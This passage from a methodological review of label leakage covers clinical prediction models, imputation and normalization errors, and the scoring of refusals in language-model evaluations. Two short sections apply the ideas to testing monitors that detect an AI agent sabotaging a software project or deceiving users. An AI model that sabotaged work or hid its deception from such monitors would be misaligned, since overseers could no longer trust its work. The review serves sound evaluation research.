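Ramadan and colleagues therefore recommend using storage time, which is when the record system saved the value. An input is allowed if its storage time is no later than prediction time. The rule also covers corrections if the system keeps a history of changes. If a doctor corrects Wednesday's entry on Friday, a test of a Wednesday forecast should use the uncorrected entry. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) similarly recommends reconstructing and freezing the information visible when someone asks for the prediction.

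No filter can make the ICD codes in MIMIC safe to use as inputs, because the database holds only their final version, without timestamps or a history of changes. Codes from earlier admissions are safer, though hospitals may still edit them during disputes with insurers. Ramadan and colleagues also want each paper to include a short availability statement that gives the source and timing assumptions for every class of input. Readers could then spot the leakage without access to the data.

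### Drugs that reveal an unrecorded diagnosis

Some inputs are stored before the outcome is recorded but exist because a doctor already knew or suspected the answer. Checking storage times cannot catch them. This happened in the hypertension model whose most important inputs were blood-pressure drugs. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, built the model on health records covering almost 95% of the population of Maine. They removed everyone with a recorded diagnosis of hypertension and used one year's records to predict who would receive a first diagnosis the next year. Of the 169 inputs in the final model, 98 were prescriptions.

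The label was a diagnostic code, not a blood-pressure reading, so a patient already taking lisinopril could count as a new case when a clinic entered the missing code. The dataset began in January 2013, so the search for earlier diagnoses in the training group apparently went back only one year. In that group, 11% received a "first" diagnosis within a year, although nearly half the group was under 35. That rate would be easier to explain if many of those diagnosed already had hypertension.

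The model placed 41,329 people from the later test group in its highest risk category, and 51% of them received the diagnosis within the year. That result is less impressive as a forecast of disease if the model was partly predicting when a clinic would record the diagnosis. Some of the drugs also treat heart failure or angina, so a prescription doesn't always reveal the label. The model was already in use in Maine when the paper appeared.

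### The Epic Sepsis Model

The best measurements of this kind of leak concern a sepsis warning system from Epic Systems, a large vendor of hospital record software. The model scores patients every 20 minutes during their stay, and its inputs include antibiotics. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined its scores for 77,582 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. They took each patient's highest score before each of three cut-offs.

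| Scores counted | AUROC | Share of sepsis cases flagged | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the criteria and before any sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test counted as signs of treatment. In 85% of sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Researchers usually test such models with the middle cut-off, which respects the order of events but still includes many scores from after staff had begun to act. With the earliest cut-off, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so a flag did not help identify sepsis.

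The model's AUROC depended on which type of order set the cut-off. It was 0.53 when only scores from before a blood culture order counted, and 0.61 when only scores from before a fluids order counted, almost the same as the 0.62 for the middle cut-off. Doctors may order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis, which would explain why the AUROC fell most when scores from after the culture order were excluded.

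An earlier cut-off also gives the model less data, a median of 22 clinical orders instead of 79, which explains part of the fall from 0.62 to 0.47. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographic data and past visits, with no orders. Its score also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. If that fall of 0.09 reflects the harder task, about 0.06 of the Epic model's fall of 0.15 can be attributed to its use of orders. This is a rough estimate, because the two models differ in other ways and nurses may check worrying patients more closely.

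Even the earliest cut-off probably comes too late to exclude the influence of a doctor's suspicions. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* points out that doctors may suspect an illness before they order anything, and this undocumented suspicion may still influence the inputs. Written notes are especially hard to clean. According to *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (2026), notes can reflect a decision before anyone formally makes it. Modellers typically filter notes by timestamp, drop discharge summaries and delete words that name the outcome, but these steps don't remove a note that merely anticipates the decision.

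### Unequal observation windows

A test can leak even if every value in it is legitimate, because where each record starts and stops can reveal the outcome. Lasko and colleagues describe a common mistake in which positive cases run from admission to the onset of sepsis, while negative cases run from admission to discharge. The model can then recognize negative cases by the time since admission, or by an event typical of the last days of a stay, such as coming off a ventilator.

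*A case study on deep learning label leakage* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2023) describes such a leak, which a Duke University team found only after running its model live. The team had trained a neural network to predict sepsis in children within six hours. The network reached an AUROC of 0.936 on test data and 0.937 on patients from a later period. In a two-month silent trial, with its alarms hidden from the clinicians, it raised about 30 alarms a day instead of the expected 2 and flagged almost every child in the emergency department within an hour of arrival.

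In the training data, the records of children with sepsis stopped at onset, after 39.6 hours on average, compared with 77.3 hours for the other records. The network learned to associate short records with sepsis, but every newly arrived patient has a short record. The team had padded short records with zeros, and a normalization step turned this padding into a signal of record length. Retraining without that step lowered the AUROC to 0.782. The team had not found the problem when testing on later patients because they fed all the data into the network at once, whereas the live system received new data step by step, as it would in use.

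*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) measures the effect of equalizing the windows. It pairs each patient without sepsis with a randomly chosen sepsis patient and ends both records after the same number of hours. On MIMIC-IV, this lowered the AUROC by 0.14 when the model made one prediction six hours before the end of the record, and by 0.06 when every hourly prediction counted. Without the pairing, the single prediction for patients who never had sepsis came shortly before discharge, when they were usually stable and easy to distinguish from sepsis patients.

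When only the highest score counted, as in the Michigan study, pairing raised the AUROC by 0.04. A longer record is more likely to contain a high score by chance. Suppose each hourly score has a 2% chance of crossing the alarm threshold through noise alone, independently of the others. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%, over 10 hours, and 1 − 0.98⁸⁰, or 80%, over 80 hours. Long negative records therefore make a model look worse than it is.

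This may have affected the Michigan figures. Half of the sepsis patients there met the criteria within 5 hours, while half of the other patients stayed for more than 86 hours. If all the scores from those longer stays counted, chance peaks in them would have lowered the AUROC. That could help explain a value below 0.5 and part of the comparison model's fall.

Equal windows aren't always the right choice, because the records in a test should end where they would end in use. The paper favors counting every hourly prediction without pairing, since a ward monitors all its patients until they leave. On intensive-care data from Berlin, pairing hardly changed the results except for the highest-score method, where it added 0.08.

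### How much do models depend on care decisions?

A pre-registered test suggests that the dependence can be small. In March 2026, before they had access to the data, researchers planned to test whether sepsis models mainly learn how intensively staff are treating a patient. Removing the inputs that reflect care decisions lowered the AUROC by only 0.003 on 65,241 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, and none of the four criteria the researchers had set in advance supported their hypothesis. The same removal lowered the AUROC by 0.076 in data from 208 US hospitals, but that analysis was exploratory, so it only suggests a difference between academic and community hospitals.

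The removed inputs held some information about the label, even though removing them caused a drop of only 0.003. On their own they gave an AUROC of 0.660 with logistic regression and 0.729 with boosted trees. The drop may have been small because the remaining inputs carried the same information. A lactate result, for example, exists only because someone ordered the test. The AUROC of 0.901 for biological inputs could also reflect a leak, because the label, Sepsis-3, is computed partly from organ measurements.

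Removing inputs also does not show whether a model gives an early warning, which is what Kamran and colleagues asked. Even without information about orders, a model may recognize sepsis from fever and a racing heart only after the doctors have. To test for early warning, researchers have to move the cut-off. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends that studies state the moment of prediction and the gap before the outcome. Where local habits affect the label, it also recommends repeating the analysis with a definition that excludes antibiotics.

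### When the time rule is too crude

*A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care*, by Davis and colleagues, argues that timing alone does not determine whether an input leaks. Under the framework, modellers consider the cadence, perspective and applicability of a prediction, and some leakage counts as appropriate. The hospital cases suggest how each of these three considerations could change the judgement about an input.

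Cadence matters because a model that runs every 20 minutes can use a blood culture ordered at noon, while a model that scores patients once, at admission, cannot. Perspective matters because a hospital office counting last year's sepsis cases is looking back, so it can properly use discharge codes. Applicability matters because the Ghent model could correctly rank patients in palliative care as likely to die, perhaps from information available at admission, but their doctors would learn nothing from the ranking.

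There seems to be a good case for keeping inputs that reflect clinical judgement when a model gives a second opinion on a patient whom doctors are already investigating. Lasko and colleagues observe that a radiologist wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and they see no reason why a model should not use the same information. This is a poor defence of using such inputs in an early-warning system, because that system is meant to notice patients before the doctors do.

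The framework's weakness is that it depends on judgement, so two careful modellers could disagree about the same input. A program can check storage times, so it makes sense to apply the time rule first, as a minimum, and then ask for each remaining input whether the system is supposed to work without it.

### Recording who produced each input, and when

The way developers collect transcripts can introduce the same faults into a safety test. Suppose a developer wants to test whether a monitor can catch an AI agent sabotaging a software project while the agent is still working. The developer takes the harmful transcripts from incident files and the harmless ones from ordinary logs. The notes on where each part came from might look like this:

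| Part of the input | Who produced it, and when | Consequence for the test |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's actions up to the step being scored | The agent, before the monitor must answer | Legitimate |
| A status line reading "session terminated" | An operator, after discovering the sabotage | Leaks the label; remove it |
| A message asking whether the agent really ran the tests | A user who had become suspicious, before anyone confirmed the sabotage | On time, but the monitor may only be repeating the user's suspicion; score it separately |
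| The point at which the transcript ends | The developer, while assembling the test | Leaks the label if harmful transcripts stop at the sabotage and harmless ones run to completion |

A coding test also needs such notes for its repository, since a copy may contain changes that programmers made after the task's starting point. If the monitor's verdict is its highest suspicion score over all steps, the developer should also compare transcripts of similar length, because long harmless transcripts raise more false alarms by chance.

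Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that no statistical method can reveal leakage, and that researchers need to know how each input relates to the outcome over time. The first claim is too strong, because the two-step test can reveal labels computed from inputs. But that test would not have revealed why a patient was taking lisinopril, or whether a user asked a question before or after the sabotage was discovered. A test builder can easily record this information while collecting the data, whereas someone who receives only the finished files may be unable to recover it.

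## Imputation, normalization and missing values

A test builder can leak the label into the inputs while preparing the data, even if every input was legitimate when recorded. Most real datasets have gaps, for example because a laboratory skipped a test or a government published no figures, and many mix measurements from instruments that disagree. Imputation fills the gaps with estimates, and normalization puts the measurements on a common scale. Both calculate new values from existing ones, so the new values can contain information about the label if the existing ones include the label or something correlated with it.

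Faults in how missing values are handled can inflate scores by very different amounts. Suppose a model has to predict which countries will have a civil war, and some countries have no figure for agricultural exports. The modeller could fill each gap with the average of all countries, including those in the test set. The test countries then affect one another's inputs, but their labels aren't used. The modeller could instead use the average for countries with the same outcome, say 40% of the economy for those that went to war and 15% for those that stayed at peace. Anyone who knows the two averages can then tell a country's label from its filled-in value. The gaps themselves may also reveal the label, for instance if whoever assembled the data deleted the figures only for countries at war.

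### Civil war forecasts that used the outcome

In 2016 Muchlinski and colleagues reported that a random forest predicted the outbreak of civil war far better than the logistic regressions that political scientists had long used. Its AUROC on a separate test set was 0.94. Kapoor and Narayanan re-analysed the data and found that over 95% of the values in the test set were missing, which the 2016 paper had not mentioned. Of the model's 90 variables, 70 had no value for any test case.

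Muchlinski and colleagues had filled these gaps using a routine that processed the training and test sets together and had access to the outcome variable. The routine estimated from the training data how each variable differed between war and peace. It then filled the gaps in each test case with values typical of that case's outcome, so the test set acquired the same correlations with the label as the training set.

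| Model | Corrected AUROC | Reproduced with the error | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression by Hegre and Sambanis | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Random forest by Muchlinski and colleagues | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Logistic regression by Collier and Hoeffler | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Logistic regression by Fearon and Laitin | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Based on the reproduced scores, the leak raised the logistic regressions' scores by 0.14 to 0.26 and the random forest's by 0.31. This was enough to put the random forest first, but it came second after the correction.

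The forest gained most because of how the filled-in values were distributed. Its most important variable was the share of agricultural exports in the economy. In the original data, the values for war and peace overlapped considerably, but in the filled test set, the values for peace clustered in a narrow range while those for war spread almost evenly. A decision tree can isolate that range with two cuts, whereas a logistic regression has one coefficient for each variable, so its prediction can only rise or fall steadily as the variable increases.

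Kapoor and Narayanan had to use a different imputation routine for the correction, because the original needs at least some real values for every variable. Some of the drop may therefore come from the change of routine. They also warn that, even without the leak, a test set with 95% of its values missing is a poor way to measure performance.

They then ran a simulation to show how the inflation varies with the share of missing values. They generated 1,000 cases of war and 1,000 of peace, each with a made-up GDP figure as its only input, drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 1 for war and 0 for peace. They deleted some figures at random, filled the gaps by the original method, trained a random forest on half the cases and measured its accuracy on the other half. They did this 100 times for each share of missing values from 0% to 95%, in steps of five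 percentage points. The more values they deleted, the higher the measured accuracy.

It should have fallen. When the figure is present, the best possible rule predicts war whenever it exceeds 0.5, and is right about 69% of the time. When it is missing, nothing can beat a coin toss. If m is the share of missing values, then

best honest accuracy = 0.69 × (1 − m) + 0.50 × m

At m = 0.95 this is about 51%, so almost everything above that level in the simulation came from the leak.

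The error also spread to other papers. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) trained and tested their models on the filled-in data that Muchlinski and colleagues had released. They reported an AUROC of 0.91 for their own random forest, 0.89 for the earlier one and 0.77 for Fearon and Laitin's logistic regression. When Kapoor and Narayanan filled the gaps in the training and test data separately, the scores were 0.75, 0.73 and 0.79, so the logistic regression, the oldest model, did best. Only 19% of the values in this test set were missing, so a leak can reverse a ranking even when the missing data are less extreme than in the 2016 study. Even the corrected scores may be slightly too high, because the correction routine requires the outcome of every case it fills.

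Two published critiques of the 2016 paper had missed the imputation error, and one of the critics reused the filled-in data. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that the error could be found only by reading the code, not the paper.

### A cancer test based on a virus that was not there

Normalization can encode the label in the data even when no values are missing. In 2020 Poore and colleagues reported in *Nature* that traces of microbial DNA could distinguish between types of cancer, with most of their models 95% to 100% accurate on 17,625 samples from the Cancer Genome Atlas, a public collection. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues (2023) identified two serious errors in *Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*. Much of the DNA that the software had classified as bacterial was human. The other error arose in the normalization, which was meant to remove technical differences between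 batches of samples, such as those from different sequencing centres.

One clear example is *Hepandensovirus*, a virus that infects crustaceans. It was the most heavily weighted input in a model for recognizing adrenocortical carcinoma, a cancer of the adrenal gland. Its raw count was zero in all 79 adrenal tumours, and only one of the 17,625 samples contained any trace of it. After normalization, 71 of the 79 tumours had the same value, 3.078874655, and only 77 other samples had a value that low or lower.

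Gihawi and colleagues print the resulting rule with the inequality reversed, as a value greater than 3.078874655. That rule would miss the 71 adrenal tumours with exactly that value and flag almost everything else. Their counts, and the enlarged view of the smallest values in their plot, fit a rule of "at or below" instead. The "at or below" rule finds 90% of the adrenal tumours and wrongly flags 0.4% of the other samples, which gives an AUROC of about 0.95. Its precision is only 48% (71 of 148 flagged samples are adrenal tumours) because the cancer is rare in the collection.

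To find out how much such tags could contribute across all the cancers, Gihawi and colleagues selected 12,803 tumours and 66 groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero, so the raw data contained nothing a classifier could learn from. They replaced the zeros with the corresponding normalized values and ran the original code. The median classifier found 94% of the tumours of its target type and correctly rejected 90% of the others. Fourteen of the 32 classifiers had an AUROC at least as high as that of the published versions.

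*Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure* (Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer, 2023) suggests how the tags arose. The first step of the normalization used a tool designed for gene activity in a single organism, and it turned zeros into other numbers. The second step adjusted those numbers for technical factors, including the sequencing centre. Since particular centres tended to handle particular cancers, this adjustment could also track cancer type. The original team had replied that the adrenal tumours' values differed by only 0.006, which they considered insignificant, but a learning algorithm can place a cut-off between two values however close they are.

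Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) defended the original study in *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*. They wrote that the cancer type was never an input to the normalization. They compared classifiers built on raw and normalized counts within each of seven sequencing centres, and found that the classifiers had equivalent AUROCs and relied on similar microbes. A newer correction method designed for microbiome data supported the same conclusion. They also repeated the analysis with their critics' pipeline and still found differences between cancers.

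The 2023 blog post *Supervised normalisation can bias microbiome analyses* explains that the normalization received the sample type, such as primary tumour or normal tissue. Sample type is the label for the study's classifiers that separated tumours from normal tissue. Other classifiers separated one cancer from another, and their label could have entered the normalization only indirectly.

The blog post simulates how this kind of normalization can create a signal. The simulation generated 200 samples in four batches and gave each sample one of two fake diseases that had no effect on its microbes. The normalization used the fake disease as the variable to preserve. When the diseases were spread randomly across the batches, the normalized data showed no obvious difference between them. When one disease was much more common in some batches than in others, the normalized samples clustered by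 disease.

The comparison within sequencing centres is weaker evidence than it seems. If a tag works by marking the centre, it would disappear when all the samples come from one centre, so raw and normalized data could agree there even if the pooled data were badly distorted. Samples from the same centre also came from different hospitals and parts of the body, which could explain some of the remaining differences between cancers.

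*Nature* retracted the paper on 26 June 2024. According to the notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, expert review had confirmed that some findings were affected and that the corresponding conclusions were no longer supported. All the authors agreed to the retraction. The notice does not specify which errors were decisive, or how much of the accuracy came from the normalization and how much from the misclassified human DNA. By the time of the retraction, other researchers had cited the paper 610 times, and more than a dozen studies had reused its data.

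### Layer normalization and the length of a hospital stay

The Duke University sepsis model described above, whose fault was discovered only in live use, normalized values inside the neural network. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of a group of values from each value and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Tang and colleagues had made every record 168 hours long, with zeros after the real data ended, so records with more zeros had a smaller mean.

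Suppose, for simplicity, that each real hour contributes a 1 and each hour of padding a 0. The records of children with sepsis averaged 39.6 hours, so their mean would be 39.6/168, or 0.24. The other records averaged 77.3 hours, so their mean would be 0.46. Because the network subtracted this mean from every hour, its values for the third hour of a stay depended on how many hours were still to come. This leaked future information even though each measurement was at the correct hour. In live use, a child who arrived three hours ago would have a mean of about 0.02, which is even lower than the sepsis average, and so would look even more like a sepsis case.

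Removing the layer normalization lowered the AUROC to 0.782 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.440 to 0.01, which suggests that the retrained model would be of little use as an alarm. The team kept the network's other settings unchanged, so some of the drop may have come from settings that no longer suited the modified network.

### Deleted codes that left a trace

In 2008 INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, ran a data-mining contest in which entrants had to identify cases of hospital-acquired pneumonia from patient records. The diagnosis codes in the records contained the answer, so the organizers deleted the pneumonia codes and left the rest of each record unchanged. In *Medical Data Mining*, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) explain how the deletion helped their winning entry.

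Each hospital record had four fields for diagnosis codes and a marker that distinguished medical conditions from entries such as bills. If a patient's only diagnosis was pneumonia, deleting the code left four empty fields next to a marker for a medical condition. Every record like this in the test data was a positive case. The winners, whose entry scored an AUROC of 0.88, estimate that the leak alone gave 0.84, slightly above the second-place entry's 0.83.

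The team had found the pattern and added it to the model as an input, but the model also reached 0.88 without it, probably because their software for combining the tables had captured the leak automatically. Even a simple logistic regression could pick up the leak by accident. It scored 0.80 when it treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity, and 0.88 when it treated the number as a category, which gave "no codes" its own weight. Rosset and colleagues recommend investigating whenever such a small change brings such a large gain.

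Filling the empty fields might not have helped. *Imputation for prediction* (Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2024) explains that a flexible model can learn to treat the average value as a code for "missing". Its experiments on 19 datasets also show that explicit markers for missing values can improve predictions. Such markers are legitimate if the gaps will arise in the same way in real use, as when a doctor sees no reason to order a test. In the contest, the gaps that hinted at the answer existed only because the organizers had deleted it.

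Missing text could also leak the label in a test of a deception monitor. Suppose a developer removes an AI agent's admissions of wrongdoing from the deceptive transcripts because they would make the test too easy. If the honest transcripts have no such cuts, the monitor can recognize deception by a missing turn or an abrupt change of subject. Making similar cuts in the honest transcripts would reduce the problem, though collecting transcripts that need no cuts would be better.

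### Which preparation errors matter most

Sharma (2026), in *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, measured the effects of five errors using eight datasets, three kinds of model and five random splits into training and test data. For each of the 600 combinations of error, dataset, model and split, Sharma compared a correct procedure with a leaky one. The table gives the average change in AUROC in percentage points (1 point is 0.01).

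| Error | Does it use test labels? | Change in AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling all the data together | No | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Filling gaps with the median of all the data | No | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 |
| Copying a fifth of the test cases into the training data | Yes | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 |
| Selecting inputs before the split | Yes | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 |
| Target encoding before the split | Yes | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 |

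Target encoding replaces a category with the average label of its members. If a hospital has two patients in the data and one died, both receive the value 0.5, and each patient's own label has half the weight in that average. In a category with c members, the weight is about 1/c, so small categories leak more. Sharma tested this with random categories unrelated to the label. The encoding added 5.87 points when categories had about two members, 2.87 points with five members and 0.61 with fifty.

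These results suggest that using the inputs of other test cases to fill gaps is often a minor fault. But Sharma deleted only 20% of the values, at random. The results may not apply when the gaps follow a pattern or the test cases come from a later period, and they don't cover carrying the last known value forward. In earlier theoretical work, Moscovich and Rosset showed that data preparation steps that ignore the labels can bias a score in either direction.

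The experiment did not include imputation that uses the label, which was the error in the civil war study. That study's random forest score was inflated by 0.31, or 31 points on Sharma's scale, almost 13 times the average effect of target encoding. The comparison is rough because the civil war data had far more missing values, but it shows why an auditor should look for uses of the label first.

### How to fill gaps without using the test labels

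If imputation leaves the outcomes out in the training data, the filled-in values weaken the relationship that the model is supposed to learn. Imputation must therefore use the outcomes in the training data but not in the test data. *Construction and assessment of prediction rules for binary outcome* (Mertens, Banzato and de Wreede, 2020) describes a way to meet both requirements with ordinary software. The method works with cross-validation, which divides the data into parts, or folds, and tests the model on each fold in turn.

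1. Remove the outcomes of the held-out fold, so that the software treats them as missing.
2. Fill the gaps in all the data, using the outcomes of the training cases only.
3. Discard any outcomes that the software has estimated for the held-out fold.
4. Fit the model to the filled training data and use it to predict the held-out cases.
5. Restore the real outcomes of the held-out fold and score the predictions against them.

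The procedure then starts again with the next fold. Because imputed values are uncertain, Mertens and colleagues repeat the process several times with different estimates and combine the results. On two medical datasets, averaging the predictions from these runs gave more stable probabilities than merging the models into one before predicting.

In this procedure, the held-out cases still contribute their inputs to the imputation. Le Morvan and Varoquaux use a stricter procedure, fitting the imputation to the training set and applying it unchanged to the test set. This is closer to real use if a model will see one patient at a time. Many imputation packages cannot do this. Le Morvan and Varoquaux name two earlier benchmark studies that fitted the imputation to both sets together. Another study fitted a separate imputation to each set, which avoids mixing them but can make the imputed values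 follow different patterns in training and test.

### Missing answers in model evaluations

When evaluators test a language model, the missing values are usually in its output. The model may refuse, run out of time or give an answer that the grading program cannot parse, and the evaluators then have to decide what score to record. A poor decision can distort the result as badly as label leakage, but it is a different error because it corrupts the score without giving the model any information about the correct answer.

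Suppose a model refuses 200 of 1,000 questions about dangerous biology and answers 480 of the other 800 correctly. Its score is 48% if refusals count as failures, 60% if the evaluators exclude them, and 68% if they count as successes. In general, if m is the share of missing answers and q the success rate among the rest, then the score with every answer present would lie between

(1 − m) × q and (1 − m) × q + m

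The range is as wide as the share of missing answers.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, counting refusals as failures can hide an ability that someone could still use by bypassing the model's safeguards. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) shows the size of the effect on ordinary medical questions. On benchmarks where Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 often refused, it ranked last of four models when refusals counted as wrong and first when they were excluded. On PubMedQA, a test based on medical research papers, it correctly answered 81.3% of the questions it did not refuse, while the other models scored 71.7% to 76.6% on the full set. This comparison may overstate Fable 5's relative accuracy if the questions it refused were harder than the rest.

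Evaluators can also record refusals as failures without noticing. *The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) examines how the date in a model's instructions affects its test results. With some dates, the small model Llama-3.2-3B refused to answer, and the grading program marked the refusals as wrong answers. The paper recommends reporting refusal rates alongside accuracy. In *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of linguistic and literary analysis, 47 of Fable 5's responses scored zero because safety guardrails had blocked them.

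Counting every missing answer as wrong can be reasonable. *JMed48k* (2026), a benchmark built from Japanese medical licensing exams, does so because an exam measures correct answers and because the rule keeps the number of scored questions the same for every model. This reasoning suits an exam better than a test of dangerous capabilities, where evaluators want to know what a model could do if it tried. *PentestEval* (2025), which tests models' ability to break into computer systems, reruns refused tasks instead of counting them as failures. There were only 6 refusals in 648 runs, so the choice made little difference.

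Tests of safe behaviour often count missing answers in the model's favour. *UniSAFE* (2026), a safety benchmark for models that handle both text and images, includes blocked requests and error messages in its "non-harmful" rate. GPT-5 had a higher rate than Gemini 2.5, but *UniSAFE*'s separate figures for refusals and safe outputs show that most of GPT-5's non-harmful results were refusals.

Evaluators also disagree about what an empty reply means. In a test of whether models refuse risky biology requests, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) counts an empty reply as a refusal without further review. *BioTIER* (2026), by the test's developers, instead grades the model's reasoning if it can be recovered, since the reasoning might contain the requested information. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), which tests AI agents on biology tasks, counts a run that produces nothing as "not blocked".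 The same technical failure can therefore raise a model's safety score in one test and lower it in another.

On the MASK benchmark, a test of honesty, much of a good score can come from answers that are neither honest nor dishonest. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (*The MASK Benchmark*, 2025) first pressure a model to say something false, then ask it about the same fact in neutral terms. A contradiction counts as a lie, but evasive answers and cases in which the model has no consistent belief do not. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies.

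In Ren and colleagues' main table, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the lowest share of lies, 26.6%, and therefore a score of 73.4%. No model in their comparison was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases, so at least 27 points of Claude's score must come from evasion or the lack of a consistent belief. The scoring rule is defensible because declining to answer is not lying, but a developer could raise a model's score by training it to be evasive. They also publish the three shares separately, which would reveal such a change.

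Some tests instead count safe responses as failures. *MemRiskBench* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks, counts refusals as failures by default, even in two risk categories where refusing is the safe response. It also reports scores that count those refusals as passes.

Judge models also produce missing values. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined to grade a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none of them. In *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect judges, the grading program could not extract a yes or no from 7.09% of 84,088 responses. The share was 22.3% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.05% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also varied with the experimental condition, so dropping the unusable responses could bias the comparison. Both papers calculate how far the results could move if all the missing verdicts went one way.

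If few answers are missing, a simple check may be enough. *RefusalBench* (2026) lost 6 of 13,395 trials to timeouts and verified that they followed no pattern. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) counts unusable verdicts as failures, but confirms that excluding them or counting them as successes would give the same results. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values, excludes refusals, then repeats the analysis with each refusal replaced by the item's most common answer.

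When many answers are missing, no method of filling them in can make the score reliable. *ManagerBench* (2025) asks models to choose between a safe option and a harmful one that serves a business goal. Most models failed to choose in less than 5% of cases, but a version of Gemini with a limit on its reasoning failed to choose in 44.51%. Without assumptions about those cases, its rate of safe choices could lie anywhere in a range about 45 percentage points wide.

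## Identifiers and data sources that reveal the label

In the previous section's cancer study, the sequencing centre was a clue to the type of cancer. This kind of link between source and label can leak the answer even when every calculation is correct. Test builders often take positive cases from one source where they are plentiful and negative cases from another. Anything in the input that identifies the source, such as a serial number, the brightness of an image or the layout of an email, then also indicates the label.

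The size of the effect depends on how unevenly the sources supply the two labels. Suppose source A supplies a share a of the positive cases and a share b of the negative ones, and source B supplies the rest. A model that recognizes only the source ranks every case from A above every case from B. AUROC counts a tie between a positive and a negative case as half, so

AUROC = a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = ½ + ½(a − b)

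The first term covers pairs in which the positive case comes from A and the negative one from B. The bracket covers pairs from the same source, which tie. If hospitals A and B each supply 1,000 X-rays, with 300 pneumonia cases at A and 30 at B, then a is 0.91, b is 0.42 and the AUROC is about 0.74. Within either hospital, the model is no better than chance. If every positive case comes from A and every negative case from B, the AUROC is 1.0.

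### Patient numbers that predicted cancer

In 2008 Siemens Medical Solutions ran the KDD Cup, a yearly data-mining contest, on breast cancer detection. The training data came from images of 1,712 patients, 118 of whom had cancer. Siemens software had picked out 102,294 suspicious spots in the images and described each with 117 unexplained numbers. The data also included a patient number, which should have been unrelated to cancer. The winners, Perlich, Melville and colleagues, report in *Breast Cancer Identification* (2008) that this number divided the patients into groups with very different cancer rates.

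| Patient number | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

On these counts, a rule using only the four ranges would have an AUROC of about 0.95 for identifying the patients with cancer. The team chose the boundary at 4,870,000 after seeing the labels, which inflates this figure, but the pattern also held in the contest's test data.

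The contest had two tasks, and the leak affected them very differently. The first was to rank the spots so that radiologists would find as many cancer patients as possible while checking few false alarms. The maximum score was 0.1, and dividing a score by 0.1 gives the average share of cancer patients found. In the team's trials, adding the patient's group to a simple model raised its score from 0.0834 to 0.0882, or from 83% to 88%. Those trials used half of the training patients, about 59 of whom had cancer, so the gain was roughly three patients.

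The second task was to list as many healthy patients as possible without including anyone who had cancer. Without the patient number, the team's models typically made their first mistake within about 200 patients. With it, they reached about 1,100, because nobody in one large group of patients had cancer. The team submitted a list of 1,020 and won by a wide margin.

Perlich and colleagues guessed that the groups came from different institutions, perhaps a screening clinic and a treatment centre. According to Rosset and colleagues, the organizers later explained that they had combined data from different periods to get more cancer cases.

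### Why deleting the identifier is not enough

Siemens could have repaired the data by deleting the patient number if that had been the only leak. The winners suspected that the images also revealed the patient's group, for instance through differences in how the machines were calibrated. To test this, they tried to predict the group from the 117 image measurements, using only non-cancerous spots. Cancer was more common in some groups, so if cancerous spots had been included, a model could have guessed the group by recognizing cancer.

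A model could identify the lowest-numbered group from the measurements with an AUROC of 0.865, and the highest-numbered group with 0.75. Perlich and colleagues concluded that every entry had probably benefited from the leak, including those that ignored the patient number. The experiment shows that a model could recover the source from the images, but it did not measure how much any entry gained by doing so.

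Chest X-rays have the same weakness. Lasko and colleagues explain that a powerful model can learn from the pixels which machine took an image and what that implies about the patient. In data from several hospitals, it can infer the hospital and use that to predict disease. They also describe a common pattern across clinical prediction, in which a model fails at a second hospital, recovers when the developers add that hospital's data to the training set, and then does little better than chance at a third.

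A model may fail at a new hospital even if it was not recognizing the old one, because disease rates and label definitions also vary between hospitals. CheXNet, a model for reading chest X-rays, had a further fault because its developers first split the data by image, which put images of the same patients in both the training and test sets. The model still failed to transfer to other hospitals after they corrected this.

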